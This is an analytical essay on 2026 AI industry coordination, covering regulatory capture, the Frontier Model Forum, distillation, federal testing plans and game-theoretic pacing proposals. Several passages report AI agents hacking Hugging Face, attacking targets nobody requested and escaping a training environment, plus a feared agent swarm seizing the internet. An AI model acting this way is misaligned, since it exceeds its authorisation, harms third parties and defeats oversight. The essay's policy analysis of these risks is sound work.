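Defenders of open-weight models, who made their case in an open letter in July 2026, have the most to fear from such a strategy. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how people use it, fix a fault or withdraw it. A developer that releases its model's weights can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. If a rule requires monitoring or withdrawal, a closed developer can pay to comply, but an open one may be unable to comply at all.

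They also argue that open models make people safer. *A FINRA for AI?*, a newsletter by Kahn (2026), links to a report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight an automated cyberattack because the safeguards in American models hindered its defence.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies the officials are trying to regulate.

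The accusers also have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Meta was giving away its models when LeCun made his accusation. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how an industry can complain of regulatory capture in order to oppose all regulation. Sacks's later position is hard to reconcile with a general worry about large companies writing the rules. According to Kahn, by July 2026 Sacks had left the White House, and he said that Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

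### What experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too much. The view that companies want weaker rules fits these fears better than the view that they want to shut out competitors.

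The interviews also produced a list of the ways in which companies gain influence.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
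| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Experts interviewed in 2024 also had to imagine what rules the industry would write for itself, because the companies had not yet published detailed plans for federal testing. Three such proposals were public by July 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

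If the leading companies were trying to shut out competitors, the Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to organise the effort. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). SpaceX's AI unit, Mistral and every Chinese developer did not belong to it, though they may not have wanted to join.

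The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists demanding conditions. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have a safety process that could delay or stop a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. Most startups would fail the first condition, but the Forum has a good reason to want members who build dangerous models, since its purpose is to share what they know about them.

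The Forum has also loosened its definition of a frontier model, whereas a cartel would tighten it. At its launch, the Forum counted only models that surpassed the most advanced existing ones, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. It now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, according to its page *Our mission*, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders could qualify.

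The Frontier Model Forum makes most of what it produces free to outsiders. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and protecting their weights from theft. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members can also privately warn each other about vulnerabilities and threats. Companies outside the Forum miss those warnings, but the Forum cannot stop them from selling models.

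A more plausible worry is that the members' own practices will become legal requirements for every company. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Leading companies have to change little to obey a law that matches what they already do, but a competitor with different methods has to change them or explain them to a regulator. Still, legislators have a good reason to start from existing practice, because they know that some companies can follow it.

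The Forum says it has a policy of not lobbying, although American tax law allows business leagues of its type to lobby. But federal law doesn't count testimony to a congressional committee or written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying, and the Forum provides both. It has sent five sets of comments to the government, including one on the White House's AI strategy.

In his testimony, Meserole said that he would not advocate specific policies, but he then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share. The Forum runs one of the existing channels, so he was making a policy request, though a mild one that would not burden a startup.

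### Joint action against distillation

The Forum's work on distillation is much closer to what the exclusion view predicts, because the targets are competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese developers distilling their models in breach of their terms of service.

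The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from that February, explains the main methods. A developer can ask a strong model to write out its reasoning on hard science problems, then train its own model on the questions, reasoning and answers. It can also ask the strong model to correct a draft chain of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade.

A copied model can pick up the original's skills without its safeguards. Meserole warned that hackers working for foreign governments could use such models against the United States, and that anyone could misuse them if the copies' developers released the weights. This is a real safety concern even if the copies take no customers from OpenAI.

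But the companies also have an obvious commercial interest. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that people largely regard researchers' use of distillation as legitimate unless they are building a commercial competitor. The Forum bases its own distinction on permission, treating distillation as authorised when a company copies its own model or when an open model's licence allows it. This rule would allow someone to make an unsafe copy of an open model but forbid a careful rival from making a safe copy without permission.

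Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the government has reasons to act beyond protecting companies, because the copied abilities could reach the Chinese military. It also complains in the same passage that Chinese developers get these abilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them.

Stopping a rival from copying your product doesn't keep it out of the market, since it can still train its own model. The more serious risk is to honest customers. The Forum acknowledges that people also use every one of these methods for harmless purposes, which makes copying hard to detect. If three companies share a list of suspicious accounts and one of them adds a startup by mistake, the startup could lose access to all three.

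The effort had not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier by July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahn reported that many observers suspected distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American developers' intellectual property.

### Three plans for federal testing

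In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis each published a plan for testing frontier models before release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. Eight days later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) published its detailed Advanced AI Framework alongside his essay.

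On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the "most capable" models, with no threshold given | Any developer whose model reaches benchmark scores that the new body sets |
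| Who sets the tests | Developers run their own, and outside evaluators check the results | CAISI, in part with developers | The new body, at first in consultation with the companies |
| Who can block a release | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody | The new body, once its tests become mandatory |
| Open-weight models | Covered if the developer meets the thresholds | No separate rules | Explicitly covered |

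This was partly coordinated. Hassabis spent months briefing the leaders of rival labs and the Trump administration before publishing his plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman called the plan thoughtful, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it excellent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found "remarkably similar prescriptions" in Hassabis's plan, Amodei's essay and Altman's separate Financial Times proposal for a US-led international forum. But the testing plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis differ on whether anyone could stop a dangerous release, which is probably the most important question about them.

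### Who could stop a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test a model and recommend changes but could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

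The test in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release, so it would be a poor way to shut out a competitor. The plan fits better with the view that companies want weaker rules, especially as it would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could abolish those laws years before the federal tests worked. Bullock (2026) makes a related complaint in *Congress Should Do Something* about the federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted. He calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its preemption is so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

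One part of OpenAI's plan could hurt competitors, though. Federal agencies would stop using unevaluated frontier systems, and the evaluation would cover the whole system, including its safeguards, instead of the model alone. A company that hosts its own model can easily arrange this. An open-weight developer often doesn't know what system its customers will build, so it could lose government business even if its model is no more dangerous than a hosted one.

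Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse model releases. Axios reported that he wanted this from the first day, but Anthropic's framework offers several options and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. One option would let the agency act only by suing the developer. Another would require the agency to hold all models of similar ability to the same standard, which would make it harder for a large company to use the agency against a smaller one.

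Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This requirement could eventually exclude more competitors than either of the other plans, because it would apply to foreign and open-weight developers of any size.

### Who would write the tests

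The details of the tests matter more than the wording of the law. Khan argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks the industry wrote is in effect the industry's own regime. If companies help choose the tests, they could emphasise dangers their competitors handle badly and leave out those they handle badly themselves. She also notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself instead of building a market of private testers.

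A similar problem arises when AI companies pay for the tests. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Its proposal would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards.

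Hassabis anticipates part of this objection. The board of his proposed body would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and he told Axios that the independent members would be a majority. The body would eventually write secret tests without the companies' help.

FINRA's record suggests that such a body would be too lenient. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, FINRA labelled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label. Kahn reported that whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Leniency could help shut out competitors if it extended only to the body's largest funders, but not if it extended to every company.

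### Whether equal rules are fair to open models

The main dispute about open-weight models is whether it is fair to judge them by the same test as closed ones. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. A closed developer can point to filters on its servers and staff who ban dangerous users. An open developer can't rely on these, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. An open model is therefore more likely to fail the test than an equally capable closed one.

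People who fear catastrophic misuse will think this result is correct, because a filter that users can switch off gives less protection, and a developer can't take back released weights if they turn out to help someone make a biological weapon. People who support open models will reply that the tests count the harm openness could do but not its benefits, such as letting defenders study a model or keeping a few companies from controlling the technology. The tests could be designed honestly and still favour closed companies, so the outcome alone would not show that those companies had plotted to shut out competitors.

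### The evidence from thresholds

The theory of raising rivals' costs works best when a small company has to pay as much to comply as a large one. The frontier laws that companies have supported mostly avoid this. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework uses the same revenue threshold but also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In the $20 million example, the company with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing.

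A threshold can still protect large companies from growing competitors. Khan calls OpenAI's tests a "tollbooth" for any startup about to reach the frontier. A $20 million bill would take 4 percent of revenue from a company that makes exactly $500 million, compared with 0.03 percent from the largest company. But Anthropic's spending test covers only companies that already spend at least $1 billion a year on research, so the same bill would add at most 2 percent to their research spending. That seems very unlikely to determine who can afford to build frontier models, since computing costs so much more.

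The trade associations' complaint that SB 53 exempted smaller developers is better evidence of a wish to burden smaller competitors. But it is still ambiguous, because a small company can build a dangerous model and the associations were trying to defeat or weaken the bill anyway. OpenAI had wanted those developers exempted.

Hassabis's plan has no revenue threshold, so a small company would be exempt only while its models stayed below the frontier. That makes sense if danger depends on what a model can do, but it means a startup would face the full cost of testing as soon as it built something good enough to compete with Google. Hassabis expects frontier status to bring prestige, which could help a startup find customers but could also steer customers away from developers without that status.

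### Rules that bind their authors first

All three plans would apply immediately, or nearly so, to the companies that proposed them. Anthropic is well above the thresholds it proposed, and it had recently dealt with a blocked release. In June 2026, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted.

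This suggests a simpler reason for the companies to agree by July. If the government was going to interfere with releases anyway, a known procedure was better for them than a sudden order. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". This reason can't explain everything, since he had been building support for his plan for months, but it explains why even a company that disliked regulation might now ask for some.

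Hassabis's plan also had support from companies with little reason to want fewer AI developers. Kahn reported that the chief executives of Box and Block endorsed it. Neither company trains frontier models, and as buyers of AI, both would probably pay more if competition fell. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It expects other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, to put pressure on a regulator also.

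Large AI companies worry most about competition from each other, and testing rules could affect that competition too. A compulsory delay most hurts whichever company has the best unreleased model. In July 2026 that was probably not Google. Kahn cited Bloomberg reporting that Google had postponed its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model still did poorly on some coding tests. Hassabis's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs, which would give a company that had fallen behind time to catch up. Nothing shows that this was his motive, and Google would have to slow down as well.

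## The view that companies unite because none can slow down alone

On this view, AI companies act jointly because each wants more time to make its models safe and can get it without losing ground only if they all slow down together. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers, researchers and investors to its rivals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in the summer of 2026. Suppose companies A and B each choose between pacing and racing. The table shows invented payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

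| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't solve this, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

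Companies train one model after another, though, so they play this game many times. Suppose each company paces until the other one races, and then races for good. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Write w for the weight the company gives to the next round compared with the current one. The later losses add up to

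w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

This cancels the gain of 1 when w is one half or more, so pacing can hold if both companies care at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

Slow detection makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can race for n rounds before its rival notices, the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ ½. If each round lasts three months and a breach stays hidden for a year, n is 4 and w must be at least 0.84.

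A company also gives future rounds less weight if the game might end. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the next model will settle the race for good, it can't give the following round a weight above 0.4. The main reason companies give for pacing AI is the prospect of models that build better models. That prospect also lowers the weight, because such models could make a lead permanent.

A penalty can make pacing worthwhile even in a single round. A company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than 1 is enough if every breach is caught. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

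The payoffs in the table may also be wrong. If executives are frightened enough of a catastrophe, pacing together might be worth 5 to each company instead of 3. A company that expected its rival to pace would then want to pace too, and only doubt about the rival would stop it. Public statements could then help a lot by reducing that doubt, although they would be nearly useless in the original game.

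A price cartel has the same structure. If "pace" means keeping prices high and "race" means cutting them, the table describes two companies that would both profit from fixing prices but are each tempted to undercut the other. They would also solve the problem the same way, by watching each other and punishing whoever cheats. So we can't tell from the game alone whether companies are cooperating on safety or colluding.

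The table leaves out everyone except the companies. A price cartel makes customers pay more and gives them nothing in return. A slowdown might protect the public from a dangerous model, but it would also delay useful ones, and companies that no longer had to outdo each other could spend less on computing or charge more. Four chatbot subscribers have already sued over the September statements. The terms of an agreement are therefore more informative than the fact that rivals made one. Companies that agree on safety tests and let outsiders check the results have a better defence than companies that agree on release dates.

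### The July statement

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July.

The signers wrote that the world could not yet slow AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken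 to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. He thought the companies wanted the option of slowing down later.

A first-day copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signers included Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

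OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline from The Information that The AI Daily Brief cited. The headline did not mention Google or Meta. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. This makes the letter better evidence of OpenAI's position than an ordinary staff petition would be, but OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing it, since the request was for the government to act.

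### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had by then taken a more expensive step by pausing its own model training, which Altman said the Hugging Face hack had forced it to do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also attributes the pause to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy.

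The pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use had left the company short of computing power. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training frees up computing power for paying customers, so this pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems.

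Outside pressure for a joint slowdown was also growing. A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was publicly calling for the race to slow by 9 September. Altman then told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

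### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

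Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

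His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, permanently. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
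3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that, in practice, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

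The first step mainly helps detect breaches. An evaluator inside a company should notice one much sooner than a rival who has to wait for the next product, so pacing can hold even if companies care less about the future. But evaluators don't impose penalties, so the plan relies on other companies reacting or governments stepping in.

### What the rivals endorsed

Elon Musk replied first, about an hour after the essay appeared. He quoted it and added "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz. This was surprising because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But he did not single out any of the three steps or promise that SpaceXAI would do anything.

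Altman wrote ninety minutes later that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Over the following days he went further than the other two. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, ABC News reported. He also welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or antitrust exemption to work on safety. He did not name a speed limit that OpenAI would accept.

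Hassabis replied that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He didn't commit Google to evaluators. He chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, so he may have had less freedom than Altman or Musk to make promises for his whole company.

Of the four men, only Amodei and Altman had promised a specific step, and both had promised the same one. The four had not agreed on how much to slow down. Getting every frontier developer to agree on a pace would be difficult, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed.

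### Proposals to limit capabilities

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could use to set a shared limit. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

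log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, the log-perplexity is about 0.69.

Pachocki expected major new abilities to appear when models reached a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, and he expected current safety checks to work less well by then. He therefore proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

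OpenAI also published its own scores. Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the scores and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the US write pacing into law. His five-part outline would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits so that AI never fully took over its own development, and slow progress at the frontier more generally. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. The timing was good because Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress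 in January, as Stanton (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A law could also add the penalty that the first essay's plan for evaluators lacked.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

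They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In terms of the game, they had suggested how to define pacing but not how to detect or punish racing.

OpenAI's plan also differs from Amodei's in what it limits. A speed limit slows progress without stopping it, while a capability limit doesn't restrict a company until it nears the limit, and could then stop the company indefinitely if the safety research doesn't work out. The capability limit could be much stricter, depending on where the companies set it and how they measure it.

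### Anthropic's answer on measurement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. This is a small example of the repeated game working, because OpenAI gave up some secrecy first and its main rival did the same twelve days later.

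Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool, but wrote that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete pacing scheme would have to make up for them. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

OpenAI's scores support this objection. Thezvi noted that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. If companies had adopted a limit based only on perplexity in 2023, it would have missed most of what made their models more useful and more dangerous by late 2025. However, Pachocki said the limits should use other measurements too.

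Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim explained that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is 70 for both before dividing by N. A company that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 140 scores 0.50, so the second company's model wrongly looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this problem if the companies all tested their models on the same text.

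A flawed measure matters more here than in ordinary research. If two companies disagree about what counts as crossing the limit, they can suspect each other of cheating, and in the repeated game suspicion is enough to restart the race.

### What the companies did without waiting

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November and plans to bring them in from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Amodei wrote that the company had taken first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed law.

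OpenAI published its perplexity scores and promised to accept evaluators. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it also paused training and testing of its strongest models. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The companies made the larger steps depend on others. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress require coordination across the industry, and his third step depends on other governments. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. When Anthropic published its measurements, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. This suggests that it was moving faster than it would under the agreement it wanted.

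Companies act alone when they have little to lose and wait for others when they might lose their lead, roughly as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But a company that never intended to slow down would probably do the same. OpenAI's pauses are the most useful evidence because the company acted alone and made at least some sacrifice.

### The objection that companies are free to slow down now

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the most direct objection on the night Amodei's first essay came out. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an attempt to influence the election.

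The companies reply that slowing down alone would mostly help whoever kept racing. In the table, a company that slows down alone gets 1 and its rival gets 4. A company can sincerely want an agreement and still refuse to go first, so refusing doesn't prove what Sacks says it does.

But this reply doesn't excuse a company from slowing down a little on its own. Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down by as much as their lead over China. The same reasoning applies to companies. One that is four months ahead of its closest rival could spend some of those months on safety without falling behind. It would give up part of its lead, which Amodei says Anthropic has done several times. Sacks's test is reasonable if it requires the leader to use some of its lead, but unfair if it requires a deep slowdown from one company.

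The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the second half of Sacks's argument, saying that regulatory capture doesn't explain why companies would ask for a pause. A company that had captured its regulator would normally want permission to sell more, or rules that burdened somebody else. It seems odd for a company to try to exploit the public by asking the government to slow down the company's most valuable work.

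Tabarrok's point is strong evidence against the idea that the companies only want weaker rules, but weaker evidence against the idea that they want to collude, because cartels do restrict their own output. If a pause froze every company in its current position and let them all cut their spending, the leaders might profit from it. One test for this motive is whether the companies would accept a pause without that benefit, such as one that stopped them from training more capable models but left them competing on price for the existing ones.

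### The objection that companies should not police themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry should design its own oversight. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

Karpf is particularly critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the law requires it. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually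 apply for staff jobs, and that if they earn the same, the money probably comes from funders with a stake in the company.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's first essay already asked governments to require the other companies to have evaluators, and his second was mostly about legislation. A voluntary arrangement can also help while Congress debates a law, because evaluators can learn what access they need and legislators can copy what works.

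His narrower worry about who has the final say is harder to answer. In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers mostly have to take METR's word for its findings.

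Those redactions also illustrate the companies' argument. Some of the evidence that would let rivals trust Anthropic would also help them overtake it. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see all the evidence without passing it on to competitors, so companies that really want pacing have a good reason to prefer public inspectors to private ones.

### China

Even if the American companies agree to slow down together, a developer outside the agreement could still overtake them. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei acknowledges the problem, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

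Amodei hopes his plan will gain an extra year or two, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had almost matched the best American models in July. If the American lead is only a few months, companies in democratic countries can't gain a year by themselves without falling behind. They would need a deal with China or a longer lead. Amodei wants to keep American export controls to lengthen the lead.

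A slowdown might shrink the American lead by fewer months than it lasts. If Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models through distillation, they will also progress more slowly when there are fewer new American models to copy. But nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on distillation, so it would be risky to base a policy on this effect.

According to ABC News, Amodei considers several levels of international agreement possible. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get China to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that satellites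 could count missile silos but can't show what a data center is training.

Some of the easier cooperation has begun. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but the two governments will probably need something like it before they can trust each other enough to cooperate further.

### Stock-market listings

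Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf points out that the company had been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released the same day as the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

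OpenAI does give something up by delaying its listing, but it could have had other reasons to wait, and it can still list later. Going public doesn't by itself make Anthropic less careful. Amodei would argue that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and staying ahead takes a lot of money.

The more serious concern is that investors who watch quarterly results may push a company to give less weight to later rounds of the repeated game. Pacing holds only if each company gives those rounds enough weight. Investors also have a lot to lose, since Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A chief executive who slowed down alone would have to explain to shareholders why a competitor was taking the company's customers. Slowing down would be much easier to explain if the same limit applied to the competitor.

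## Which companies join which coalition, and where they split

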